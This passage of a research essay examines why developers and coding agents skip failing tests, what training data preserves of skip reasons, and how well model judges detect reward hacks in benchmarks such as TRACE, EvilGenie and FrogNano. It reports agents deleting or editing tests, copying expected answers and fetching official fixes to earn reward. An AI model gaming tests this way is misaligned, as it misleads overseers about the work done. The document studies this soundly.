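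The 68% is still somewhat uncertain because the researchers relied on the issue records and don't report running the tests. Developers sometimes close an issue without solving the problem. In Ignite, a distributed database, they closed IGNITE-9920 as "won't fix" and left the test off because it was too difficult to maintain.

Closed issues are even harder to interpret when the skip depends on the platform. In *On the Implementation of OS-Specific Tests*, Job and Hora (2025) found 303 markers in CPython's tests that check the operating system, and 82 of them (27%) had an associated issue. These markers and similar checks inside the tests were linked to 170 issues, only three of which were still open.

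Closed issues don't establish that nearly all of these skips are stale, since a developer might report that a test can't work on a certain system, add the skip and close the issue. Job and Hora say they can't tell whether the issues led to the tests or the tests revealed the issues. Finding out which skips are stale would mean reading each issue, and often running the test on the system in question.

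The same problem arises with ordinary code comments. *Wait For It* (2019) uses the term "on-hold" for comments in which a developer admits to a temporary solution and is waiting for some event or for a change elsewhere. Flink's TODO fits this description. *Automated Identification of On-hold Self-admitted Technical Debt* (2020) reports two such comments in Hadoop that had outlived the issues they were waiting for:

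- One said that a return type would change after HADOOP-6223. The change had already happened, and the developers accepted a patch that removed the comment.
- The other said that a piece of code should be marked as deprecated along with the package in HADOOP-1230. That issue was resolved too, but nobody had made the change, and the developers thought it complicated enough to need a separate issue.

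Neither comment was about a skipped test, but a skip could end up in either situation. A program can look up an issue number and find that the issue is closed. It would still have to run the test to determine whether the skip can simply be removed or more work is needed.

### Deleted tests

A developer who wanted to hide a failure could also delete the test. In *Understanding Test Deletion in Java Applications*, Bhatta, Kendemah and Jha (2025) studied how often and why developers delete tests. They went through 449,592 commits in seven Java projects and confirmed 24,431 deleted tests by hand. This took more than a month, partly because thousands of apparent deletions were tests that had been renamed, moved or merged.

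They investigated the reasons in six of the projects, leaving out a large Android suite that contains only test code. They first checked whether the program code that a test called had disappeared, rather than relying on what developers had written. They then ran the remaining tests in the version just before the deletion.

Of the 7,326 deleted tests in these projects, 91.4% were obsolete, mostly because the code they tested was gone. Another 7% still passed. Only 114 tests, or 1.6%, failed, and all of them were placeholders in the date library Joda-Time that developers had written to fail. The researchers found no case in which a developer had deleted a meaningful failing test.

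A test suite can get weaker without anyone trying to hide a failure. Removing 103 of the 518 passing tests reduced how much code the suite exercised, and nearly all of those 103 were in one project, the code checker PMD. The researchers suggest that developers may not look at code coverage when they remove tests.

Together with the Java sample of disabled tests, this suggests that developers tend to disable tests that fail and delete tests that no longer have a purpose. The two studies covered different projects, so the contrast may partly reflect each project's habits. Bhatta and colleagues may also have missed some failures, because they classed a test as obsolete once they found that code it called was gone, without running the test. A failing test that a developer deleted along with the faulty code would therefore count as obsolete.

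## What can a model learn about skipping from human code?

Kim and colleagues could read the test, the commit message, the bug report and the rest of the project's history to find out why a developer had disabled a test. A model in pretraining gets only what the builders of its training data kept, in the order they arranged it. A condition or comment beside the test nearly always survives. The reason may also be in the commit message, the bug report, the reviewers' discussion or the log of the failing run, but these are less certain to survive.

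### Snapshots of files

The Stack v2 is a large public collection of code that *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications*, a 2025 survey, calls the current industry standard. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues built it and trained the StarCoder2 models on it, as they describe in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024). From each GitHub repository, they took only the latest revision of the main branch, without its history. For the export test from earlier, the training data would therefore include the `skipif` line, the words "fails on Windows, see issue 412" and any comment nearby, but not the message of the commit that added the line.

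The team also collected issues and pull requests (proposed code changes). Together these supplied about 31 billion of the 913 billion tokens for the largest model, compared with 775 billion for source code. A pull request document contains the title, description, changed lines and review comments, so a reviewer's question about a skip can appear in the same document as the skip.

Issues are separate documents. The published template includes an issue's title and discussion but not its repository name or number. Even if the training data includes the discussion of issue 412, the template doesn't connect it to the skip marker that cites it.

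Lozhkov and colleagues filtered out pull requests that nobody had approved or merged, so the data leaves out cases where a reviewer rejected a whole change because it hid a failure. It can still include discussions in which a reviewer objected to a skip, the developer removed it and the project then merged the change.

The reason for skipping a test can also be in the training data but too far from the test for the model to connect the two. StarCoder2 first trained on sequences of about 4,000 tokens, typically a few hundred lines of code, and later on sequences of 16,000, with a repository's files in random order. According to *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025), the models use a sliding attention window of 4,096 tokens. Each token draws directly on text within that window, while earlier text can affect it only indirectly, through the model's successive layers. This could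 be a problem when the explanation for a skip is in a shared helper file.

### Commits and joined documents

Other collections record changes to code. According to *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026), CommitPack pairs a file's contents before and after each of 57.7 million commits. *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes a set of 74 million commits. Each example begins with the commit message, the project's README, its directory structure and five relevant files, and the model must then predict which files changed and how. This order is good for learning from reasons because the explanation comes before the edit. But it helps only if the developer wrote an explanation, and some commit messages read just "Disable Test".

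Several recent collections go further and put the issue and the change in one document. Developers use them in mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning. In *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) added the titles and descriptions of linked issues to the pull requests, because a pull request's description often only cites an issue, as in "Fixes #123", and GitHub stores the issue's text elsewhere. Of 16.4 million pull requests, 3.05 million passed their filters, and they trained on about 2 million. They kept only source files in 12 programming languages, so the data keeps skips in Python tests but not those in configuration files.

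The fullest documents come from NVIDIA. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) combine a snapshot of the repository with the pull request's description, linked issues, review discussion and patch, where available. These documents make up 40.8% of their training mix, and the model trains on up to 256,000 tokens at a time. One document could include most of the places where Kim and colleagues looked for a reason.

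Joining can still lose or alter the reason for a skip. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) takes the problem description from a linked issue if there is one, and otherwise from the pull request. Read literally, this discards the pull request's description whenever a linked issue exists, even though a developer would probably use that description to explain a skip added along the way.

*daVinci-Dev* (2026) keeps the issue, the pull request, the relevant files and the edits together, and one of its two subsets also includes comments and reviews. But it uses a language model to rewrite commit messages that are too short to be informative, such as "fix" or "update". Given the message "Disable Test", the model could describe the edit or guess why the test was disabled. If it guessed, the training data would contain a reason that no developer gave.

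Some recent collections don't link code edits to the discussions that explain them. *OctoLong* (2026) lists GitHub discussions and code from The Stack v2 as separate sources. *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (2026) keeps the text of issues and pull requests but masks the code in them, because it aims to teach the language of software practice. A model trained on that text would get reasons without the edits they explain.

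Build logs are the scarcest source. Singhal and colleagues note that pull request data lacks the environment's response, so they add system and build logs separately, as 1.2% of the mix. *daVinci-Dev* adds 3.1 billion tokens of agent runs in working environments. These runs show test output together with the edit that follows it, but another model wrote the edits, so the data would also include any habit that model has of skipping tests.

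| Where the reason is | The Stack v2 | Seed-Coder's commits | Joined issue and pull request documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition, reason string or nearby comment | Yes | Yes, if the change or the retrieved files include it | Yes |
| Commit message | No | Yes, before the edit | In some, possibly rewritten |
| Issue | In a separate document | Only if the message quotes it | Yes, if linked |
| Review discussion | Yes, in pull request documents | No | In some |
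| Build log | No | No | Rarely, and usually in a separate document |

### What the training objective rewards

Let *x* be the text available to the model at a point where a skip could come next. Let *S* be 1 if a skip does come next, and *V* be 1 if there is a valid reason for one. Pretraining minimises the average of −log *q*(*S* | *x*), where *q* is the probability that the model assigns to what actually follows. The best possible *q* is the true frequency in the data. If *x* doesn't reveal whether the reason is valid, that frequency is an average over both cases:

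P(S=1 | x) = P(V=1 | x) · P(S=1 | x, V=1) + P(V=0 | x) · P(S=1 | x, V=0)

Suppose that 30% of the tests in a given kind of file have a valid reason for a skip, and that developers skip 80% of those tests and 10% of the rest. Without access to the reason, the best prediction is the same for every test:

0.3 · 0.8 + 0.7 · 0.1 = 0.31

If the text does show the reason, the best predictions are 0.8 and 0.1, and the average loss falls from 0.89 to 0.54 bits. Training therefore pushes the model to use a valid reason when the text shows one. When the text doesn't show the reason, no amount of training on it can teach the model to separate the two cases.

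Training may do little to improve a model's predictions about skips, because skips are rare. In the Java projects, fewer than one commit in a hundred disabled a test, so predicting skips better barely changes the total loss.

A bigger difficulty is that the loss rewards the use of any text that predicts a skip, whether or not it is true. Let *R* be the stated reason. If developers who write a false explanation go on to skip the test as often as those who write a true one, then

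P(S=1 | x, R, V=1) = P(S=1 | x, R, V=0)

and working out whether the explanation is true doesn't improve the prediction at all.

The order of the text also affects what a model can learn. In `@pytest.mark.skip(reason="...")`, the marker comes before its reason, and both come before the test. A model that processes a file from start to end therefore has to predict the skip before the reason. The reason string can teach it what to write after a skip marker, but not when to skip. A comment above the marker can help teach that, as can a commit message or an issue that precedes the edit.

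Fill-in-the-middle training partly makes up for this. It moves a piece from the middle of a file to the end, so the model predicts that piece with the text from both sides in its context. Lozhkov and colleagues applied this to roughly a quarter of their file chunks. The context can then include the body of the test when the model predicts the marker, although the reason string will often be in the missing piece too.

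### Three things a model might learn

Human code could teach a model to add a skip with no explanation, to add one with text that looks like a reason, or to add one only when a valid reason holds. These lessons lead to different behaviour.

| What the model learned | When it would skip a test | What reason it would give | What it would do if issue 412 didn't exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bare edit | Where the nearby code resembles code in which people skip tests | None, or a stock phrase | The same as if it did |
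| The edit plus reason-like text | Where an explanation is already there or is easy to write | A specific one in the project's style, true or not | Possibly cite it anyway |
| The edit only with a valid reason | Where the facts support it | One that matches the facts | Not cite it, and not skip on the strength of it |

The second lesson could lead a model to invent issue numbers. In the training data, a number nearly always follows "see issue", so a model can learn to write one there. But nothing in the test file determines which number. The best prediction spreads the probability over many numbers of about the right size, and the model writes one of them. A model can therefore invent a number simply by predicting well, without any aim to deceive.

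A model that had learned the third lesson would need more than a true reason for a skip, because the reason given for skipping the century test can be true even when the skip is evasive. A file snapshot doesn't record what the author was asked to do, but a joined document often does, because it contains the issue followed by the change made in response. If most merged changes made in response to bug reports repair the bug, a model trained on them could learn that a skip is an unlikely response to a request for a fix. There seems to be no published count of how often the merged change is a skip instead.

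A model could also learn to handle some reasons for skipping differently from others. It might base a skip on whether Windows actually lacks a feature, since it can often recognise that from the code, but rely on plausible wording when the reason is a bug described only in the issue tracker.

All three lessons can fit ordinary training data fairly well. If most of the reasons given for skipping tests in human code were true when developers wrote them, a model that responds to the wording makes nearly the same predictions as one that responds to the facts. The predictions differ when the facts change but the wording stays the same, and that change is rarely visible in the file alone.

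### Old skips take up more of a snapshot

A reason for skipping a test can also be true when the developer writes it but out of date by the time somebody copies the file. The longer a skip stays in the code, the more likely a snapshot is to include it. Kim and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of the size of this effect, although they didn't calculate it themselves.

Suppose a group contains *n* disabled tests, which stayed disabled for an average of *d* days. The group's expected share of the tests disabled on a random date is *n* · *d* divided by the sum of *n* · *d* over all groups.

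| Outcome by the end of the study | Tests | Mean days disabled | Share of all disabled tests | Share on a random date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-enabled | 918 | 61.8 | 30% | 5% |
| Deleted | 848 | 158.7 | 28% | 11% |
| Still disabled | 1,251 | 797.4 | 41% | 84% |

A snapshot from a random date would therefore contain few of the tests that developers later re-enabled. About 84% of the disabled tests in it would stay disabled until the end of the study, compared with 41% of all disabled tests.

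The calculation has several weak points:

- The study's end cuts off the last group. Some of those tests would have stayed disabled for much longer, and developers may have brought others back soon afterwards.
- The source table may report averages of averages. Its caption refers to "average time", and its shortest time for a re-enabled test is 8.4 days, even though developers re-enabled some accidentally disabled tests immediately.
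- It treats every date as equally likely and assumes that a test's duration doesn't depend on when in the period a developer disabled it.
- Some of the tests were commented out or had lost their `@Test` annotation, so they weren't skips in the strict sense.

The 84% isn't the share of skips that were stale, either. Developers had fixed the underlying issue for 68% of the still-disabled tests in the manual sample, but on a random date in the study period, some of those fixes hadn't happened yet. The result does suggest that a snapshot overrepresents skips that nobody came back to. A snapshot taken after a developer re-enables a test also shows no sign of the earlier skip.

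A collection of edits has a different balance because it counts each change once, however long the result lasts. The Java projects would contribute 3,111 changes that disable tests and 1,011 that re-enable them. Singhal and colleagues include documents that follow a file through its commits from oldest to newest. These could show a model a skip that is added when a bug appears and removed when the bug is fixed, which is close to what the model would need to learn that a skip is temporary.

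If a collection keeps every version of every file, a skip that developers leave in place appears in it many times. Chopra estimates that such a collection is about 19 times as large as the current code for a typical repository, and 89 times as large for a mature one. Builders can remove near-identical files, but the standard program for this ignores dates when it chooses which version to keep, so the remaining version might contain a skip that developers have since removed. In Chopra's tests, the program kept the current version of only 40% to 52% of files. Sorting the files newest first raised this to 94%.

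Even The Stack v2, which takes one revision per repository, contains outdated files. Chopra cites research by Jahanshahi and Mockus, who found that 17% of the dataset's files have newer versions in their repositories, and that some of those versions include bug fixes.

### Do models use the reasons they are given?

A visible reason for skipping a test matters only if the model uses it. Experiments with code comments suggest that models use explanatory text but often follow it even when it is wrong. None of these experiments involved skipped tests.

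*On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) found that models trained on code with comments were two to three times better at fixing bugs when the code they were tested on also had comments. Models trained without comments also did better when comments were present, especially the larger DeepSeek-Coder. This fits the prediction that training rewards the use of helpful text and counts against the idea that models learn only bare edits.

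Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to Itself While Coding*, tested whether the content of comments matters by having weaker models continue from comments that stronger models had written. Comments from correct solutions raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt by 17.2% on average, while comments from failed solutions gave no reliable gain. Comments written for a different problem lowered that share by 20.8%. So the content of the comments did affect the models' performance, but the models didn't reliably ignore irrelevant comments.

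The effect of comments varies widely between tasks. In *Revisiting the Role of Natural Language Code Comments in Code Translation* (2026), adding model-written comments changed the success rate by between −90% and +435%. *Inside Out* (2025) summarises earlier work in which incorrect comments substantially harmed generated tests, while missing comments had little effect. It also cites a study of long code files in which most models did better after the researchers removed the comments.

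*CodeCrash* (2025) tested models on code with misleading comments, with and without an instruction to ignore the comments. When DeepSeek-V3 answered directly, it solved 67.8% of the problems with the original code and 39.7% with misleading comments, and the instruction raised this only to 41.8%. When it reasoned step by step, the figures were 92.1%, 70.2% and 82.1%. The models in this experiment date from 2024, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

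If skips work the same way, a comment such as "flaky on Windows" would make a model more likely to skip a test whether or not the test was flaky. That would be closer to the second lesson than to the third. But following a false comment doesn't prove that a model can't recognize it as false, since these tasks offered little reason to doubt the comments and few ways to check them.

There is less evidence about reasons for skipping a test that appear in other files. Singhal and colleagues compared two ways of ordering a repository's files: alphabetically, and by placing files that import each other next to one another. The second ordering made the code easier to predict for stronger models and harder for weaker ones. They suggest that this ordering exposes connections between files that the weaker models haven't yet learned to use.

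They also cite Sapronov and Glukhov, who found that most of the benefit of training on whole repositories came from the model getting used to longer texts, and less from how the files were put together. A joined document therefore lets a model connect an issue with a skip, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Conditional skips as good examples

Many skips have their reason in the code, so the case so far may be too pessimistic. If a test calls `os.fork` and its marker turns it off on Windows, both facts are in the same file, so they survive in a snapshot and in most other formats without an issue tracker. A model can find the same pairing in many unrelated projects and learn that `os.fork` doesn't work on Windows, as well as that developers skip such tests there.

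Such skips are common in the Python projects that Job and Hora studied. Most operating system markers there were conditional skips, and about six in ten of the markers gave a clear explanation. Many of these reasons also stay valid. For example, Windows still doesn't support forking, so an old skip for that reason is as good an example as a new one. The Java study missed most platform skips, so we can't assume the 84% figure applies to them.

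This is probably the strongest reason to expect some models to learn the third lesson, at least for skips involving platforms and missing libraries. It is weaker for other skips. A condition shows where a test is skipped, but only sometimes why. For example, `sys.platform == "darwin"`, which is true on a Mac, can be used to skip a test that needs a Linux feature or one that fails at random on Macs and that nobody has investigated. Job and Hora found both platform limits and flakiness among the reasons developers gave for skipping tests.

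A model could also learn to write conditional skips without learning that the condition should reflect whether the feature can work. It might then turn off a failing test with a condition that happens to be true on the machine that runs the tests. To notice this, a reader would have to check whether the feature really can't work on that machine. The code sometimes shows this, as it does with `os.fork`, but it doesn't for the export test, because a platform limit and a path bug would both make that test fail on Windows.

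## Can models recognise an unjustified skip?

To recognise an unjustified skip, a model has to consider the facts behind the stated reason as well as its wording. In human code the wording usually matches the facts, so a model's judgments of real skips wouldn't show which it relied on. Minimal pairs of cases that differ only in whether the skip has a valid reason would show this. Researchers have so far tested models on related tasks, such as finding skip markers, spotting flaky tests and detecting reward hacks.

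### Changing only the reason

Suppose a contributor has to make the calendar function faster. The century test already fails because nobody has written the century rule, and the contributor adds this marker:

```python
@pytest.mark.skip(reason="century rule deferred to release 2.0")
```

The project lets contributors skip tests for features it has officially put off. A researcher could keep the code, the failing test and the task the same and change only the reason for the skip.

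| Version | Stated reason | What the project's records show | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Deferred to 2.0 | The plan defers the rule to 2.0, and the current release is 1.8 | Justified |
| False | Deferred to 2.0 | The plan requires the rule in 1.8, the current release | Unjustified |
| Stale | Deferred to 2.0 | The plan deferred the rule to 2.0, and the current release is 2.1 | Unjustified |
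| Absent | None | The plan requires the rule in 1.8, the current release | Unjustified |

The judge, meaning the model that gives the verdict, must be able to open the plan. Otherwise it can't tell the valid version from the false one, and a wrong answer shows only that it lacked information. A fifth version could give no reason for the skip, although the plan does defer the rule. The skip would still be valid, so a judge that rejects it is probably reacting to the missing text. Another pair could keep the same records but change the task to writing the century rule, which would make the skip evasive.

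A simple measure of recognition is the rate of "unjustified" verdicts on bad skips minus the rate on good ones:

D = P("unjustified" | bad skip) − P("unjustified" | good skip)

A perfect judge scores 1, while one that always accepts or always rejects skips scores 0. An invented example with three judges shows why the researcher should calculate D separately for each kind of bad skip.

| Judge | Absent | False | Stale | Valid | D, absent | D, false | D, stale |
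|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks only for a stated reason | 95% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| Checks the plan, with errors | 60% | 70% | 50% | 15% | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Suspects everything | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The percentages are the shares of skips that each judge marks as unjustified. The first judge is very good at catching skips with no reason, but it can't distinguish false or stale reasons from valid ones. If 80% of the bad skips in a benchmark had no reason and the rest were split evenly between false and stale reasons, the first judge would score 0.68 overall and the judge that checks the plan would score 0.45. If the three kinds of bad skip were equally common, they would score 0.28 and 0.45. A benchmark made mostly of unexplained skips could therefore rank the wrong judge first.

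Many judges give a score instead of a yes or no, so researchers must choose a cut-off. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), judges rate each response from 0 to 10 for reward hacking. Because different judges use different parts of the scale, the researchers set a separate cut-off for each judge and environment, so that the judge wrongly flags 5% of the honest responses in a validation set. Researchers could do the same for skips by setting each judge's cut-off to wrongly flag the same share of justified skips, then comparing how many unjustified ones each judge catches.

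### Finding the marker

A model has to notice a skip before it can judge it. Santana, Santos Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM's Effectiveness in Detecting and Correcting Test Smells*, asked three models to find test smells, which are patterns in test code that make it harder to maintain or rely on. One of these is "Ignored Test", a test that someone has disabled. The researchers defined the smell in the prompt and asked for a yes or no answer.

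| Model | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 56.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 53.9% |

The Java results may be even weaker than they look. For each smell, the researchers sampled equal numbers of tests with and without it, according to an existing detection program. If the percentages they call accuracy are the share of correct answers in this balanced sample, guessing would score 50%, and the models barely beat that. The detection program also makes some mistakes, so a model's correct answer could be marked wrong.

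These models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. A text search could also find the markers, and the task didn't require judging whether a skip was justified. Santana and colleagues then asked the models to remove the smells. The models removed the smell from 25% to 33% of 40 ignored tests in Java and 70% to 90% of ten in Python. Every removal counted as a success, whatever the reason for the skip, so a model got no credit for leaving a legitimate skip in place.

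### Telling flaky tests from sound ones

"Flaky" is a common reason for skipping a test, and a judge can't assess it without some way of telling whether the test really is flaky. In *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?*, Berndt, Kessel and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3-Coder-480b to identify flaky Java tests from the test code. None of the models was specially trained for the task.

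One of the two datasets, IDoFT, comes close to a set of minimal pairs. Its 587 non-flaky examples are tests that used to be flaky and that developers have repaired, often by changing a line or two. The other 3,226 examples are flaky. In the second dataset, FlakeBench, researchers had run each of 8,574 tests 100 times and labelled 280 as flaky because they both passed and failed. (A test that fails once in 100 runs on average has about a 37% chance of passing all 100, so some of the other labels may be wrong.)

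Berndt and colleagues scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. The best scores were 0.27 on IDoFT and 0.17 on FlakeBench. For IDoFT, the published precision and recall are enough to estimate D roughly, treating "flaky" as the verdict that needs justification.

| Model and prompt | Flaky tests called flaky | Repaired tests called flaky | D |
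|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b, with worked examples | 75% | about 41% | about 0.34 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480b, with reasoning instructions only | 94% | about 91% | about 0.03 |

In the IDoFT dataset, 85% of the tests are flaky, so answering "flaky" every time would give an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.92. No model scored higher than that, and Qwen3-Coder scored 0.89 while calling nearly every test flaky.

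Earlier classifiers had scored much higher, but the researchers found that some of these scores came from shortcuts. In one project, nearly all the repaired tests contained the line `Enums.iterations=0`, so searching for `iterations = 0` was enough for an F1 score of 96%. A model judging skips could take the same kind of shortcut if, for example, valid reasons in a benchmark usually included an issue number. *NeuroFlake* (2026) calls it an open problem to build classifiers that don't rely on such surface cues and still work when the code changes slightly or one class is rare.

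The models did poorly partly because they lacked information. Two reviewers rated how likely a competent Java developer would be to call each of 50 flaky tests flaky, and their average ratings were near the middle of the scale. They thought a developer would probably notice the problem in a test that relied on the order of JSON fields, which isn't guaranteed. But in the project with the `Enums` line, a function defined outside the test changed a counter that the test relied on, and the test's code didn't show this. In a few preliminary trials, the models' answers improved when the researchers supplied the relevant code from outside the test.

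A coding agent can also rerun the test, which the models in the experiment couldn't do. A test that fails at random 30% of the time would fail five times in a row in only about one of 400 attempts, so a test that keeps failing on unchanged code is probably not flaky at that rate. The models also classified tests, whereas an agent deciding whether to skip has to classify a particular failure. Even a test with a history of random failures can fail because of the agent's own mistake.

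### Judging a whole attempt

Benchmarks for detecting reward hacks in code are closer to the question, because they are about whether an agent did the task or only appeared to. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, introduced TRACE, a set of 517 conversations between a user and a coding agent, of which 268 contain a reward hack and 249 don't. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations, and three software engineers reviewed them. For the honest ones, the researchers chose a type of hack and had the model write a conversation without it, but where it took some thought to tell. The honest conversations are therefore difficult to classify, although they aren't matched one to one with the ones that contain hacks.

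TRACE's 54 types of hack include deleting tests, weakening assertions and suppressing exceptions, but not adding a skip marker. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it was given one conversation at a time and 63% when it was given groups of conversations to compare. The groups imitate the sets of rollouts used in reinforcement learning.

The score averages two F1 scores, one for hacks and one for honest conversations, and it can understate how well a cautious judge tells them apart. A coin toss would score about 50%. A judge that flagged one hack in ten and no honest conversations would score about 43%, even though its D of 0.10 is better than the coin's 0. Claude Opus 4.5 was this kind of judge when it saw one conversation at a time, with perfect precision and very poor recall. Its low score therefore doesn't mean that it couldn't tell the cases apart at all, and a lower threshold might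 have caught more hacks with few false positives.

Deshpande and colleagues also read 34 conversations per model to see where the judges' reasoning succeeded or failed. Successful judges tended to quote the suspicious code and work out its consequences, for instance that a test would always pass because it compared two identical values. Other judges cleared a hack because the user had accepted it or the agent had been open about it.

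This is the closest evidence on how models respond to a stated reason, and it suggests that an explanation can lead a judge to accept a bad edit. The judges had some reason to consider whether the user accepted the work and whether the model was open about it, since an owner's request or an honest report can change how we should see a skip. But some users in TRACE accepted the work because they hadn't noticed the hack, so a judge has to consider what the user knew when they agreed, as well as whether they agreed.

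*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) checked model judges against human review and got much better results. Agents worked on 154 difficult programming contest problems in a folder with the tests, so the agents could copy the expected answers into their code or edit the test files. The judges saw the problem and the agent's final solution. A person then reviewed 27 cases, including every case an automated method had flagged as a possible hack.

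The reviewers confirmed 12 hacks among 308 submissions from OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. GPT-5, used as a judge, caught ten of them and wrongly flagged three other submissions, which gives a D of about 0.82. This estimate is very uncertain because there were only 12 hacks, and a 95% interval for the share GPT-5 caught runs from roughly 55% to 95%. The reviewers only spot-checked unflagged submissions, so the figures probably omit any hack that every method missed.

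Four of GPT-5's five errors were on nine problems that the researchers call ambiguous because the tests reject some correct answers or contradict the problem statement. These problems accounted for only 18 of the 308 submissions. D was a little over 0.5 on them and close to 1 on the rest.

Both missed hacks involved a problem with an incorrect test. The agent had written code to match the wrong answer, but the judge couldn't see the tests, so it could look like an honest mistake. A judge that sees a skip that cites "issue 412" but can't see the issue tracker has the same difficulty. Two of the false alarms involved code that calculated the right answer and then matched the number of decimal places that the tests arbitrarily required. This code looked like it was copying answers, but Gabor and colleagues decided it only fixed the formatting.

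The researchers also had to interpret changes to the test files. Google's Gemini CLI deleted the test script several times after its solution had passed, apparently to tidy up. They called this undesirable but not reward hacking, because it didn't help the agent pass. In another run, Gemini edited the script because it thought there was an input/output problem, and also removed the time limit. They counted this edit as a hack, even though the final solution would have passed the original script. A program that only detects edits to test files would treat all these cases alike.

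Contest problems are short and self-contained, which probably makes judging easier. Gabor and colleagues cite earlier research in which model judges did substantially worse on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from software projects. They also compare their results with those of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found hacks in 18 of 789 GPT-5 runs on more complex tasks. Its judge missed 16.7% of hacks and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs, which gives a D of about 0.79, almost as high as in *EvilGenie*. But if those rates apply to all 789 runs, the judge caught 15 hacks and raised about 35 false alarms, so only three in ten of the runs it flagged were hacks. Evasive skips are probably rare as well, so a judge that distinguishes them from legitimate skips fairly well could still be wrong about most of the skips it flags.

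### A detector that counts every added skip

*FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) includes skip markers in its definition of reward hacking. FrogNano is a small coding agent that a team at Microsoft Research trained with reinforcement learning. The team looked for hacking attempts in the agent's work on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks based on real issues in Python projects.

A program first searched each rollout for suspicious signs, such as edits to test files or commands that read the project's history, and flagged 21.3% of rollouts. Three language models then judged the flagged rollouts, and a majority confirmed attempted hacks in 2.5% of all rollouts. The filter was deliberately broad, and the judges were told in their prompt that most flagged rollouts were innocent and that a false accusation was worse than an abstention.

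The judges agreed on 93.02% of verdicts. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.746, which implies that they would have agreed about 73% of the time by chance. Agreement doesn't establish accuracy, though. In TRACE, the three best judges agreed on 90.9% of cases, yet none scored above 63%.

The paper is also inconsistent. Appendix F, on the final version of the agent, reports that the program flagged 546 of 2,499 rollouts and that 31 of those flagged were hacks. That is 5.7% of the flagged rollouts and 1.2% of the total, but the same appendix puts attempted hacks at 3.07%. According to the main text, the safeguards blocked every attempt, but the appendix with the judges' prompt presents a "confirmed effective" hack in which the agent downloaded the official fix from GitHub, submitted a matching change and received the full reward.

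Appendix F lists 17 numbered categories. RH10 applies when the agent adds a skip, an expected failure or a similar marker to a test that was already in the project. Markers in the agent's own temporary tests don't count. One confirmed RH10 finding is enough for a verdict of "hack". The team doesn't give a number for RH10 in the text, but says the most common confirmed attempt was weakening a test used for grading, which is a separate category, RH6.

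RH10 has no exception for skips with a valid reason. If the export test had been in one of these projects, adding the `skipif` for issue 412 would count as a hack whether the bug was assigned to the agent, Windows lacked the necessary feature, or the owner had asked for the skip. Other categories do have exceptions, such as RH6, which allows an agent to change an assertion if the new one describes what the correct fix does. RH14, which covers code written to get around the one reported example, allows properly limited platform checks. An agent could therefore add a correct Windows check to the program without penalty, but not to a test.

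The rule is a reasonable shortcut for SWE-bench tasks, because the agent's job is to fix a reported issue, not to manage the test suite, and a good fix seldom includes a new skip on an old test. It would work poorly for an agent preparing Firefox's tests for a new version of Windows, where Mozilla's instructions call for many skip markers. The judges might still allow some legitimate skips, since the prompt defines hacking broadly as raising the score without solving the problem. But it includes no instruction to check whether the reason for a skip is true.

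The rule also prevents the detector from providing evidence of recognition. Calculating D requires some skips labelled good, but RH10 labels every skip it covers as bad. A judge could match these labels perfectly by searching for `skip` and `xfail` in old test files.

### Recognising a bad skip and avoiding it

A model can reliably skip tests only for good reasons if it can detect some difference between justified and unjustified skips. It doesn't need to be able to explain that difference when asked.

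A model can call an edit unjustified when asked and still make it when the edit earns a reward. While working on a task, it may also never check whether the edit is justified. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gives an example from machine learning tasks with optional shortcuts planted in them. GPT-5.4 was one of two models that judged whether an agent's improvement was genuine. When GPT-5.4 was the agent, the two judges rated an average of 50.0% of its runs as reward hacking.

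The rate was 62.2% with the basic prompt and 37.8% when the prompt included a rule about what made a solution valid. The rule may have reminded GPT-5.4 of something it could already recognise, or GPT-5.4 may have learned from it what the researchers counted as valid. The comparison between judging and acting also isn't entirely fair, because the judges saw the finished run and recalculated scores, which the agent didn't have while choosing what to do.

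A researcher could use minimal pairs to test the same model on the same cases as both a judge and an agent. In separate sessions with the same records available, the model would judge a skip that somebody else had added and face the failing test itself. If it accepted the false reason as a judge and also skipped the test as an agent, the problem would probably be recognition. If it rejected the reason but skipped the test anyway, better recognition alone would be unlikely to change its behaviour.

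## Do coding agents skip tests only when there is good reason?

Coding agents often get past a failing test by changing it or by tailoring their code to it, even when their instructions forbid both. In most of the experiments that show this, the test itself was wrong, so the agents had a valid reason to bypass it but no permission to do so. These experiments only partly answer the question, because none compares the same skip with and without a valid reason, and most count skips together with other edits to tests.

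### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave agents coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. It used problems from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems, and had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests to contradict the written task. In the "one-off" version, Claude changed a single expected value. For example, a test might require 29 days for February 1900 while the task still described the real calendar. In the "conflicting" version, Claude kept the correct assertion and added a contradictory one, so the function would have to return both 28 and 29 for the same year.

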